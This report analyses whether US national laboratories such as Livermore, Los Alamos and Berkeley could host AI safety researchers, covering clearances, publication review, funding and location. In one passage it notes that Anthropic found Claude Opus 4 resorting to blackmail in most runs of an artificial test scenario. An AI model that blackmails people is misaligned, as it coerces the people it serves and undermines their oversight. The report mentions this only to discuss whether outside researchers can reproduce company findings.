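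An interpretability researcher could do nearly all of their work while waiting for a clearance, because the models, the published papers and most of the software are unclassified. A weapons designer may be able to do little in that time. Livermore also has an unclassified supercomputer, Tuolumne, which has the same design as El Capitan and is about a tenth of its size, large enough for most experiments on open models.

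The new researcher would have to stay out of classified meetings and might need an escort in some buildings. But the candidate ClearanceJobs describes was worried about privacy, not delay. At Berkeley, clearance holders must accept random drug tests, financial reporting and continuous automated checks, and must report all foreign travel, including holidays. Some AI researchers would probably refuse those conditions even if the clearance took only a week.

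### The citizenship rule

DOE processes clearances only for US citizens aged 18 or over, including naturalized citizens. Permanent residents do not qualify, and they usually have to wait five years before they can apply for citizenship.

As an exception, DOE can grant a non-citizen a limited access authorization if a specific mission urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no qualified US citizen is available. A senior DOE official has to approve the request, and the person goes through a Top Secret-level investigation. Even then, the person may see only information that the government could release to their home country. A laboratory might obtain this authorization for one exceptional British researcher, but it could not staff a group this way.

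### Limits on foreign nationals in unclassified jobs

Foreign nationals need DOE's permission even for unclassified work. Under a DOE order on foreign access, the laboratory reviews each person before letting them use its buildings, computers or unpublished information. The review is stricter for sensitive subjects and for citizens of countries on DOE's sensitive list. The list has included India, Israel and Taiwan, and DOE added South Korea in 2025. Citizens of listed countries aren't barred, but their reviews take longer.

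Since April 2025, the fiscal 2025 defense act has barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from all areas of the weapons laboratories that are not open to the public, unless DOE grants a waiver. An interpretability researcher who is a Chinese citizen therefore needs a waiver even for an unclassified desk job at Livermore.

The act does not cover Berkeley, Argonne or Oak Ridge. In March 2025, senators led by Tom Cotton proposed a similar ban for DOE's laboratories in general. Congress could add such a ban to the defense or intelligence bills it takes up every year, so a Chinese researcher who joins an open-science laboratory cannot count on keeping access throughout their career.

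Even before the 2025 ban, the weapons laboratories faced a growing number of restrictions on hiring foreign nationals, hosting them as visitors and collaborating abroad, according to the National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), a study of computing at NNSA. It recommended that NNSA develop a strategy to attract international staff.

### The $100,000 visa fee

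As of November 2026, the government was not collecting the $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers. President Trump introduced the fee in September 2025 with no general exemption for research employers. Universities, nonprofits and research organizations had to pay it or argue that a hire was in the national interest, according to *The New $100,000 H-1B Filing Fee*, advice to employers from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The fee would have added two-thirds to the first-year cost of a researcher earning $150,000.

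Official guidance in October 2025 limited the $100,000 H-1B fee mainly to people outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*. A laboratory could therefore generally hire a foreign student from an American university without paying the fee.

A federal court in Massachusetts threw out the fee policy on June 8, 2026. Appeals judges refused on July 24 to suspend that decision (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Government lawyers have appealed, and in September the government extended the underlying entry restriction for another year (Envoy Global, *Understanding the $100,000 H-1B Fee*), so the fee could return.

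Berkeley has an advantage over AI companies in hiring researchers who need visas. The law limits how many new H-1B visas companies can get each year, and most of their applicants have to win a place in a lottery. Universities are exempt from the limit, so the University of California, which employs Berkeley's staff, can apply for a researcher in any month without going through the lottery.

### How many AI researchers the rules exclude

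In recent years, students on temporary visas have earned around 60 percent of US doctorates in computer science, and the National Academies note that the international share has been rising. AI's share of new computer science doctorates also grew, from 14.2 percent in 2010 to 23 percent in 2019. A weapons laboratory that recruits new graduates for cleared AI posts has to rule out most of them.

The pattern is similar among established researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers who published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2022. Of the top researchers working at US institutions, 37 percent took their first degree in the United States and 38 percent in China. If the hundred or so people able to lead a safety team had the same backgrounds, a citizenship rule would leave about 37 eligible, and the ban at the weapons laboratories would exclude up to 38 from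 unclassified posts too.

These are rough upper limits on the damage. A first degree from China does not prove Chinese citizenship, and many researchers have since become US citizens. Many safety researchers have also come from Britain and other allied countries, whose citizens can still take unclassified posts at any laboratory.

### Four candidates

The table shows timelines for four candidates from the day they accept an offer, assuming that a citizen starts after 30 days, a foreign national's access review takes 90 days, and a Q clearance takes 170 days. Both foreign candidates are finishing doctorates in the United States, where science graduates can usually work for up to three years on a student visa.

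| Candidate | Laboratory | Starts unclassified work | Gets classified access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Livermore | Day 30 | About day 170 |
| US citizen | Berkeley | Day 30 | Not needed |
| Indian citizen | Livermore | About day 90, in an uncleared post | More than five years after a green card |
| Indian citizen | Berkeley | About day 90 | Not needed |

The citizen at Livermore spends 140 days on unclassified research before receiving a Q clearance. The Indian researcher would wait almost five and a half years, five as a permanent resident plus 170 days for the clearance, not counting the citizenship application. Indian citizens often wait years for the green card too. At Berkeley, a Chinese candidate could follow the same path as the Indian researcher, probably with a longer review, but at Livermore the candidate would need a waiver before starting work.

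### The security case and vetting at AI companies

The laboratories have good reason to be careful, because a stolen weapon design cannot be recovered and people who leave take their knowledge with them. Strider, an intelligence firm, reported in 2022 that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos had taken research posts in China, some of them in military fields. China's Thousand Talents Plan, which offered scientists money to move there, attracted more than 7,000 people within a decade, according to a *Nature* article that the National Academies quote. DOE has also sometimes been lax. In an old trade press report, Lobsenz describes an inspector general's finding that one NNSA laboratory let foreign researchers bring in their own laptops.

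This case is strongest for weapons work and weaker for interpretability research on a model that anyone can download, especially if the group publishes its results. A foreign researcher on the same site might still pick up sensitive information from colleagues or the network, which is a reason to put a safety group in a separate building or at an open-science laboratory. If an AI company lent the group unreleased weights, the group would have to protect them too, and DOE's experience with secrets would become an advantage.

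AI companies have also become stricter about security. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with companies in China. The Financial Times reported that year that Google and OpenAI were screening staff more closely. In 2025, it reported that OpenAI had begun to use fingerprint scans at some doors and to restrict information about some projects to the people working on them. This restriction resembles the government's need-to-know rule.

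But the companies' vetting is still much lighter than a Q investigation. A company can usually finish it before a new employee's first day, and most research jobs don't require citizenship. Some company jobs that serve defense and intelligence customers need a clearance, and applicants for those go through much the same process as Livermore's.

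## What must be approved before a laboratory researcher can publish, and do AI companies allow more?

A machine learning paper at a weapons laboratory normally needs approval from a reviewer trained to identify classified information, a line manager and the laboratory's classification office. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley, an open-science laboratory, face fewer checks. AI companies make their own rules and can change them at any time, and several became stricter in 2025. For research on a model that anyone can download, laboratory staff can probably publish about as freely as company staff, and they have more freedom to criticize a company's product. Review is a more serious obstacle to releasing code, trained weights and tests of what models know about weapons.

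### A paper at a weapons laboratory

Suppose a researcher at Los Alamos finds a way to detect deception from a public model's internal activity and wants to submit a paper on it to a conference. The laboratory must first put the paper through review and release, the checks it makes before anything leaves the laboratory. The main steps below come from *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021), a training guide to the laboratory's online review system, and *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018).

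1. The author uploads the paper and answers questions about it, including who paid for the work, whether it contains anything patentable and whether it came out of a joint research agreement with a company.
2. A derivative classifier, a colleague with a Q clearance and special training, compares the paper with government guides that list what is secret.
3. The author's line manager approves the paper. The manager and the classifier must be different people.
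4. The Classification Office reviews the paper and gives it a number that begins with LA-UR, for unlimited release.
5. The laboratory releases the paper to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), which runs a free public archive of the department's research.

Export control requires a separate check because classification reviewers have no authority over it. US export laws restrict who may receive certain technical information, and these limits apply even to foreign colleagues inside the United States. Under NNSA guidance, the sponsoring agency should at least coordinate with the State Department before publication if a paper contains technical data covered by the arms-export rules. A paper about deception in a public model would contain no such data, but one that tests the model on missile guidance might.

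Sandia also encourages authors to consider operational security, or whether harmless-looking details could help a spy or a criminal. Sandia National Laboratories' *Guide to Preparing SAND Reports and Other Communication Products* (2007) is old, but it gives an idea of how much counts as a release. Everything that left the laboratory needed approval, and abstracts, conference papers, journal articles and posters each had their own type of number. Sandia issued the number only after the author accepted the reviewers' corrections.

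Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Designated Unclassified Subject Areas (DUSAs)* (1995) explains that papers on certain subjects do not have to go to the Classification Office, because DOE has declared those subjects free of classification concerns. Interpretability research on public models would be a natural candidate for DOE's list. A safety group at Los Alamos should find out whether the list covers its work before it hires anyone, since this would affect nearly every paper it writes.

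An author who disagrees with a classification decision can also appeal to the Classification Office and then through NNSA to DOE headquarters, or go to headquarters directly, and nobody may punish them for it. This right covers only decisions about secrecy, so it does not help an author whose manager dislikes the paper.

### How long review takes

None of the three weapons laboratories appears to publish a target or average turnaround time for reviews. At Los Alamos, the author enters a deadline for the reviewers when submitting a paper, so urgent papers can presumably move quickly, but there is no public record of how often reviewers meet these deadlines.

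The number of qualified reviewers probably matters most. Derivative classifiers at Los Alamos are volunteers with other jobs, according to *Protecting the enterprise* (Del Mauro, 2023), an article in the laboratory's magazine. In 2019, the laboratory was losing classification experts faster than it could replace them. Diana Hollis, an analyst, warned its leaders, took charge of the office and rebuilt the team, which now includes computer science expertise.

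But Sinkula describes the volunteer classifiers as almost always senior specialists in physical science or engineering, and they are told not to review subjects they don't understand well. An interpretability paper may therefore wait for one of the few classifiers who understand it. A safety group could avoid this by having one of its own members trained as a classifier, but only if that member has a clearance.

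Even a short review is inconvenient in machine learning, where researchers often run experiments until the day of a conference's submission deadline. If review takes two weeks, the results have to be final two weeks before the deadline. Conference referees may also ask for new experiments to be done within days, and those results need approval too if researchers want to send them outside the laboratory. Still, large machine learning conferences take about four months to accept or reject a paper, so two weeks would be a small part of the total delay.

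### A paper at an open-science laboratory

An ordinary machine learning paper from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory has no classified source material to check. The laboratory follows the University of California's policy of openness in research, according to its *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*. US export rules largely exempt basic and applied research whose results researchers are free to publish.

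If a sponsor can dictate which results Berkeley publishes, the research loses the exemption and becomes subject to export controls. For example, if an AI company lent unreleased weights to a safety group and demanded a veto over its papers, the veto could also make it harder for the group's foreign members to work on the project.

Berkeley authors must address any patent issues before they publish. DOE requires all its laboratories to send their scientific papers to OSTI. Oak Ridge does some classified work, so authors there probably face more checks than those at Berkeley.

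AI research at every laboratory is also subject to the Department of Energy's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which lists machine learning among six research areas. The matrix covers dealings with China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and North Korea and with their citizens. For topics that the matrix restricts, the department says a laboratory needs a plan that controls access and protects intellectual property before publication. A group with a Chinese member might need such a plan for some of its work.

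### Why code, weights and test results are harder to release

Most machine learning papers come with code, and a laboratory reviews the code separately from the paper. Lee's *Releasing Open Source Software at the Lab* lists four reviewers for software at Livermore: a derivative classifier, the part of the laboratory that paid for the work, the partnerships office, and the office for classification and export control. Nearly 700 Livermore packages are available to outside users, so many projects have passed this review.

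The rules fit less well with how research engineers work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells developers in its *FAQ* to get code reviewed before they put it on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, even if they keep it private there. Later additions must also follow the release policy. A research engineer may change code many times a day, and Livermore staff argued in a post for 18F (2018), a federal technology office, that a laboratory cannot run a lengthy process for every change. They gave the example of Spack, a tool for installing supercomputer software that received hundreds of changes a day.

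Model weights are harder to review than papers or code because a classification reviewer cannot read them. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted more than 600 memorized passages from GPT-2, including people's contact details, by prompting the model. If a model was trained only on public text, reviewers can approve its weights based on that data. If the data includes internal reports, they would have to prove that no prompt could ever recover a secret, which no current method can do. The practical solution is to keep such data out of any model the group hopes to release.

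Partners' data creates a similar difficulty, because Livermore does not allow information covered by a nondisclosure agreement on GitHub. A group that studied a company's private model could publish its general method but might have to leave out the recorded activity that others would need to check the result.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the hardest to publish, for two reasons. First, a large collection of unclassified facts can be classified if its selection or completeness adds enough value. An evaluator might write 500 questions about weapons physics, each with a public answer, and find that the full set is classified. Second, DOE's "no comment" policy forbids cleared staff from telling uncleared people whether classified information in the open literature is accurate. If a public model describes a bomb component correctly, the evaluator may be unable to say so in a paper. A score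 such as "80 percent correct" could also be a problem if readers can see the questions and the model's answers.

These limits are sensible, because a published answer key would help anyone trying to build a weapon. They also affect few of the group's likely projects, since research on deception or on how a model represents facts can use harmless examples.

### What AI companies allow

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding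 Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," referring to the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most current language models use.

Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the company does not block papers about security flaws. DeepMind's interpretability researchers could still publish disappointing results about their own methods, as they did in March 2025 for sparse autoencoders, the type of network that Anthropic had used to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern.

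Some researchers have left OpenAI partly over limits on publishing. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and said one reason was that it was hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. In December 2025, Wired reported that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had left after complaining that the economic research team was turning into an advocacy arm. Wired also reported that the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms. An OpenAI executive told staff that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems.

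Meta was known as the most open of the large companies, but The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another review for papers from FAIR, its long-standing research group. Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR, was reportedly upset enough to consider resigning as chief scientist. He left soon afterward to start a company, though he also disagreed with Meta about its research direction.

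Companies sometimes publish safety results late as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes how a developer tested a model and the model's limits. Fortune (2025) found that the card was still missing on April 9, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the equivalent document for Deep Research weeks after launching the product.

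Interpretability is one of the more open subjects. Anthropic publishes long papers about the inner workings of its Claude models, and in May 2025 it released software that lets outsiders trace the steps a model takes toward an answer. DeepMind has released hundreds of trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. Companies have less reason to hide this work than new training methods because it is less useful to competitors building better products, and it is good publicity. Anthropic has said it generally does not publish research that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. If interpretability begins to make models much better or cheaper, companies may keep more of it secret.

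### Confidentiality agreements and what outsiders can check

Researchers at AI companies sign confidentiality agreements, and some have signed promises not to criticize their employer. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such a promise or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company apologized and released former staff from the promise.

A similar dispute began at Google DeepMind in November 2026, when London staff objected to contract terms that restrict what they can say in public (Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has removed it from new contracts (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026), but researchers want the old contracts changed too. It is unclear whether Google could enforce the restriction. Staff told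 the Washington Post that it intimidates people anyway, according to a Ukrainian summary (InternetUA, *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ*, 2026).

Outsiders can repeat some company research but not all of it. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs of one artificial scenario, and it released the code. Anyone with paid access to the model could run the same test. But without Claude's weights, outsiders could not repeat the company's interpretability work on it. They could only test whether the method gave similar results on an open model. If a laboratory group worked on open models, outsiders could fully check its published research.

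The companies have also tried to limit what invited evaluators publish. Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, 2026, because they feared leaks of trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Both had recently promised evaluators independence. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knows decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose when it has made large cuts.

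A laboratory group that tested a company's unreleased models could have its paper reviewed twice, by the company for trade secrets and by the laboratory for national secrets.

### Who has more freedom?

DeepMind's six-month embargo is probably longer than an ordinary laboratory review, but it applied only to papers the company considered strategic. Anthropic often posts interpretability papers on its own website without waiting for a journal or conference. A researcher there can likely publish faster than one at Los Alamos, though perhaps no faster than one at Berkeley.

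The topics that weapons laboratories and AI companies forbid hardly overlap. Laboratories protect nuclear secrets and sensitive technology, while companies protect their training methods, unreleased products and reputations. An interpretability researcher at a laboratory can more easily publish everything about how a model works, including its training data, provided the model is open. Writing about the newest models requires a company's permission in either place.

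Laboratories have a clear advantage in publishing bad news about commercial models because they do not sell any. Los Alamos National Laboratory states that it strongly supports researchers' right to publish and does not endorse their views. But DOE works with AI companies on the Genesis Mission, and a manager might hesitate to approve a paper that embarrasses a partner. Politics can matter too. Politico reported in September 2025 that DOE's renewable energy office had told staff to avoid terms such as "climate change", though the department denied issuing such a directive. In March 2025, Wired reported that another federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, had dropped "AI safety" from an agreement with its outside research partners. Neither case involved a laboratory's review of a paper, but a federally funded safety group would have to consider that politics could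 affect one.

Researchers at both national laboratories and AI companies are named on their unclassified papers. Each author can get less credit when a company report has many authors, as with Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, which lists more than 3,000. Interpretability papers usually have far fewer authors, and Anthropic's often state what each one did. Classified work is worse for a career than either kind of paper, because other employers may never be able to read it.

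### Does review drive researchers away?

The evidence that laboratory review drives researchers away is weak. No well-known survey or set of exit interviews has asked former staff how much review mattered to them. In 2016, Ian Lee of Livermore told FedScoop that the biggest challenge in the laboratory's open-source work was getting more people encouraged and able to contribute, because of the export-control and classification checks. His account is credible evidence that review discourages people from sharing code, but he did not say that anyone had left because of it.

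GAO reported in 2015 that officials at the Defense and Energy Departments feared that government limits on conference travel would make it harder to recruit and keep scientists. This is indirect evidence, because travel approval is a different obstacle from publication review and the officials described worries rather than measured departures. It still suggests that researchers value contact with their field enough for such rules to matter.

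There is better evidence of named researchers leaving AI companies partly over publication than of researchers leaving national laboratories for that reason. This does not prove that companies are more restrictive, because reporters follow departures from OpenAI closely and rarely notice when a computer scientist leaves Livermore. But it makes publication review a poor explanation for choosing a company over a laboratory. A researcher who cares most about the freedom to publish is more likely to choose a university, where a paper usually doesn't need approval from anyone outside the research team.

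## How do project funding and overhead shape a researcher's year?

Most researchers at a national laboratory depend on outside sponsors, often several at once, for their salary, and they or their managers spend part of each year looking for the next sponsor. Benefits and overhead can bring the cost of each researcher to twice their salary, so a ten-person safety group on ordinary laboratory pay might cost a sponsor about $3.5 million a year. In 2026 the Genesis Mission gave laboratories a new and fairly quick source of money, but DOE wanted them to spend it on using AI for science.

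### Where the salary comes from

The operating contractor has no general fund to pay for research. Researchers record their hours against charge codes, account numbers that link each project's spending to a sponsor. In one week, a researcher might charge 20 hours to a fusion model, 12 to a study for the Defense Department and 8 to a new idea. Even an hour spent helping a colleague needs a code, and charging the wrong one can get an employee into serious trouble because the government is paying.

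Most of the money comes from DOE. A laboratory requests it with a field work proposal, which sets out the research, the staff, the budget and the expected results. If a DOE program office agrees, it adds the money to the laboratory's existing contract instead of issuing a grant. DOE has long-established program offices for fields such as fusion and scientific computing, but none mainly for AI safety. An interpretability researcher would first have to convince one of these offices that the subject falls within its program.

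Laboratories also work for other agencies, which pay the full cost and usually a 3 percent DOE administrative charge. An intelligence agency that wants to know whether it can trust a language model would be a natural sponsor for a safety group, though it might want to keep the results secret.

The most flexible funding is for laboratory-directed research and development (LDRD), which each laboratory selects itself and pays for with a levy on its other work. The law sets a range of 5 to 7 percent of national security funding at the weapons laboratories, and the limit elsewhere is 6 percent of the budget. At Berkeley, 6 percent of the $1.23 billion in estimated yearly costs would be about $74 million, although open-science laboratories usually spend less than the limit. Staff compete for LDRD inside the laboratory, so a researcher who wants to start on a new subject has to persuade the director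 rather than an official in Washington. Projects normally last three years at most, and then the researcher has to find another sponsor.

### What one researcher costs

A direct cost, such as a researcher's hours or a trip to a conference, is charged to one project. Overhead covers shared costs such as buildings, guards, accountants and the LDRD levy. Each laboratory sets its own rates and revises them regularly. In the example below, benefits are assumed to add 35 percent to salary, and overhead to add 60 percent to the total of salary and benefits.

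| Item | Yearly amount |
|---|---|
| Salary | $150,000 |
| Benefits (35% of salary) | $52,500 |
| Direct cost | $202,500 |
| Overhead (60% of direct cost) | $121,500 |
| Full cost to sponsors | $324,000 |

If each project can pay $100,000 toward this researcher's cost, three projects leave $24,000 uncovered, so the researcher needs a fourth. Each sponsor will probably want its own meetings and progress reports. A large project can pay for someone full time, but few sponsors would offer that to a person starting a new line of research.

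These rates also make it harder to match company pay. With benefits and overhead, the ten-person group described earlier would cost about $3.5 million at laboratory salaries and $9.3 million at company salaries, so the difference grows from $2.66 million to about $5.7 million. Much of that increase is an accounting effect, because a better-paid researcher doesn't need more guards or electricity. The extra overhead would help pay the laboratory's shared costs and could slightly lower the rate for everyone else, but a program manager comparing two proposals still sees the full price.

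AI companies normally fund a team's staff and computing power from their own budgets. Researchers may have to argue for more processors, but they don't have to raise money for their own salaries. If an experiment works in March, a manager can move two more people onto it in April, whereas at a national laboratory those two people would still have to work their committed hours on other sponsors' projects.

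### Does split funding drive researchers away?

The best evidence is a 2023 National Academies study, which reports that researchers at the weapons laboratories often cite fragmented funding and too many projects as a source of stress. The study recommends reducing funding uncertainty and administrative work and giving staff more time to explore their own interests.

The committee was particularly worried about the end of the Exascale Computing Project, a DOE program due to finish in 2024 that had prepared software for the newest supercomputers. Much of the science and general software work had no certain funding after that. Those affected included midcareer and senior staff who had become project managers. The committee warned that the uncertainty could make it harder to keep and recruit people even if DOE eventually found the money.

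This judgment comes from people who know the laboratories, but they did not count how many researchers left over funding or compare them with those who stayed. University researchers also write proposals constantly, and many stay for decades. Split funding is probably a bigger problem for recruiting people from AI companies, who are used to working on one thing at a time.

### The calendar for a new idea

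The table gives the dates of the main 2026 Genesis competition and the usual seasons for three others. The last two award computing time, not money.

| Competition | Call opens | Proposals due | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis, Phase I | March 17 | April 28 | Mostly July 22 |
| Genesis, Phase II at the Office of Science | March 17 | May 19 | October 8 |
| LDRD | Late winter | Spring | Summer, for an October start |
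| INCITE | April | June | November, for a January start |
| ALCC | Autumn | Winter | Early summer, for a July start |

The Department of Energy (DOE) made its first selections about four months after the Genesis call, which is quick for a large federal competition, where six months or more is common. However, selection only begins negotiations, and DOE may still withdraw the offer, according to its announcement *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

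Researchers who need a lot of supercomputer time usually have to win it separately from their project funding, so a team can get money for its staff but no computer time, or the reverse. INCITE, the largest program, awards up to about 60 percent of the time on Frontier and Aurora. ALCC awards a smaller share and gives more weight to DOE's own priorities. A researcher who thinks of an experiment in July, just after the INCITE deadline, would wait 18 months for time through INCITE or 12 months through ALCC.

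This matters less for interpretability than for training large models. Many experiments on open models need dozens of processors rather than thousands, so a group could run them on a laboratory's smaller clusters. Laboratories also reserve some time on their largest machines for requests that arrive during the year. The Genesis Mission removes part of the problem by giving the teams it selects access to DOE supercomputers and companies' AI models along with their funding.

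### What the Genesis Mission paid for in 2026

In March 2026 DOE offered $293 million to teams that would use AI on more than 20 national challenges. Phase I awards range from $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II awards range from $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

At $324,000 per researcher per year, nine months of one person's time costs $243,000. A Phase I award could therefore pay for two or three laboratory researchers over that period if the team had no other expenses, and fewer if it shared the money with a university. A Phase II award could pay for six to fifteen researchers for three years, which is enough for a whole safety group.

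Of the 278 winning projects in the July round, universities lead 168, laboratories lead 87, and companies and nonprofits lead the other 23. Two weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, together employ almost 28,000 people but lead only 13 projects, according to *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026).

Phase I teams that want a Phase II award must apply by December 17, 2026, according to the Department of Energy (DOE), less than five months after the July selections. If DOE takes as long to decide as it did on the first Phase II applications, teams will hear in early May 2027. A project that started the day it was selected would have run out of money about two weeks earlier. Most projects probably started later, after negotiations, but a team that waits for a decision still can't promise anyone a job for the summer.

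None of this money was meant for AI safety. When the Department of Energy opened the competition, it listed five fields: advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and quantum information. At least nine of the 12 Phase II awards from October are for work in the natural sciences or engineering, such as predicting the shapes of RNA molecules, designing enzymes and managing geothermal reservoirs. Some of the first year's 297 teams may study how reliable their own models are, since an unreliable AI system could damage equipment such as an accelerator. An interpretability researcher could join such a team and examine what a chemistry model has learned. That would be interpretability research, but it would reveal little about deception in a general-purpose language model.

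### Did the money come from other research?

In March 2026 the Office of Science said it would merge its particle physics and nuclear physics programs. All the physicists interviewed for *Energy Department merges nuclear and particle physics programs, unsettling researchers* (Cho, 2026) expected their programs to lose money to the Genesis Mission. Young-Kee Kim of the University of Chicago, quoted in the article, also saw a practical reason for the merger, since DOE had lost too many staff to keep the same organization.

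IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, provides more direct evidence than those expectations. It found that most of the award money came from DOE's regular yearly budget or from LDRD, and a smaller part came from the 2025 tax law. Some of the awards went to efforts the Office of Science had already been funding. So Genesis has brought in less new money than the announcements suggest, but some of the money that appears to have been diverted may still be funding the same projects under a new name.

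Darío Gil, the mission's director, rejects the criticism. In December 2025 he told a House committee that the department's new AI and fusion offices would complement basic science. In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, he also disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds. The Department of Energy (2026) did continue to fund other subjects, announcing over $320 million in March for 217 university and industry projects in the physical sciences, including nuclear and particle physics. But one round of awards does not show whether those fields got more or less than before.

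The White House's budget request for fiscal 2027 supports the critics' case in at least one field. It would cut funding for DOE's modeling of Earth and environmental systems by 76 percent and direct the rest toward AI and the Genesis Mission, according to the American Institute of Physics. Funding for scientific computing would fall by only 1 percent.

Whether this counts as diversion depends on the definition. A program manager who favors AI proposals within a flat budget breaks no rule but leaves less for other researchers, and IFP's account suggests this has happened. A safety group funded by LDRD or the Office of Science would compete for the same money, and some of its new colleagues might resent it.

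Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. In early December 2026, a stopgap law due to expire on December 11 still held the laboratories at the previous year's funding levels. Agencies generally can't start new programs under such a law, so a proposal for a safety program would have had to wait even if DOE liked it.

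### Attempts to cut red tape

The 2025 reforms that loosened DOE's control over pay left charge codes in place, because federal accounting rules require contractors to show what each sponsor paid for.

In March 2026 the Office of Science also condensed its 11 operations offices into five but kept the site offices that oversee its ten laboratories (McKenzie, 2026, *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science*). Having fewer offices may mean fewer signatures, but it may also leave a smaller staff to process the same number of proposals. DOE has published little that would show which effect is larger.

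A White House memorandum in July 2026 gave science agencies 90 days to plan changes, including new ways of funding research, according to AIP. The memorandum set budget priorities for fiscal year 2028, which begins in October 2027, so researchers may not notice a change before then. The most useful change for a safety group would be to have one sponsor pay for the whole team under one charge code for five years.

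### How long the money lasts

AI companies can start and stop projects quickly. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI broke up the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed several other products.

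A competitor's new product is less likely to disrupt a laboratory project that has three years of funding. This helps with safety research that takes patience, such as running the same tests on each new generation of open models or maintaining software that other researchers rely on. According to the National Academies, the Exascale Computing Project also gave staff at different laboratories a community and a shared purpose as well as money.

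DOE also gives five-year awards to researchers early in their careers. It announced $96 million for early-career researchers in October 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). In recent years an award to a laboratory researcher has been worth around $550,000 a year, enough to cover the $324,000 cost of one scientist and most of the cost of a postdoctoral researcher. A young interpretability researcher who won one could go five years without looking for other sponsors, though the proposal would have to fit an existing DOE program.

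But federal priorities change as well, usually over a budget cycle rather than a few weeks. Argonne and Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, offered staff buyouts after their funding fell and DOE's research priorities changed, according to WTTW's *Staff Shakeup at Fermilab and Argonne as Buyouts Follow Budgeted Funding Drop*. The White House had proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by about 14 percent for fiscal 2026. A researcher who leaves an AI company for a laboratory would therefore want to know who funds the work, for how many years, and what happens if Congress changes its mind. Five years of funding for ten people at laboratory pay would cost about $18 million, slightly more than the top of the range for a three-year Phase II award.

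## Does location keep researchers away, and can university posts and fellowships make up for it?

Location makes it harder for Los Alamos, Idaho and probably Oak Ridge to attract researchers. It is not much of a problem for the laboratories as a whole, because four have sites in the San Francisco Bay Area, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Part-time university posts could bring experienced safety researchers into a few laboratories, especially Berkeley. DOE's fellowships would help less because they mostly train scientists who use AI in other fields.

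### The laboratories on the map

The table covers the laboratories with the most computing research, plus Idaho and SLAC, the accelerator laboratory that Stanford University runs. Distances are approximate, and prices are rounded for a typical home around 2025. The last column assumes a salary of $150,000, a 20 percent down payment and a 30-year mortgage at 6.5 percent.

| Laboratory | Nearest large city | Typical home | Yearly mortgage as share of salary |
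|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | San Francisco, 15 miles | $1.3 million | 53% |
| SLAC (Menlo Park) | San Francisco, 30 miles | $2.6 million | 105% |
| Livermore | San Francisco, 45 miles | $1.15 million | 47% |
| Argonne (Lemont) | Chicago, 25 miles | $500,000 | 20% |
| Sandia | In Albuquerque | $350,000 | 14% |
| Los Alamos | Albuquerque, 97 miles | $500,000 | 20% |
| Oak Ridge | Knoxville, 25 miles | $300,000 | 12% |
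| Pacific Northwest (Richland) | Seattle, 200 miles | $450,000 | 18% |
| Idaho (Idaho Falls) | Salt Lake City, 210 miles | $375,000 | 15% |

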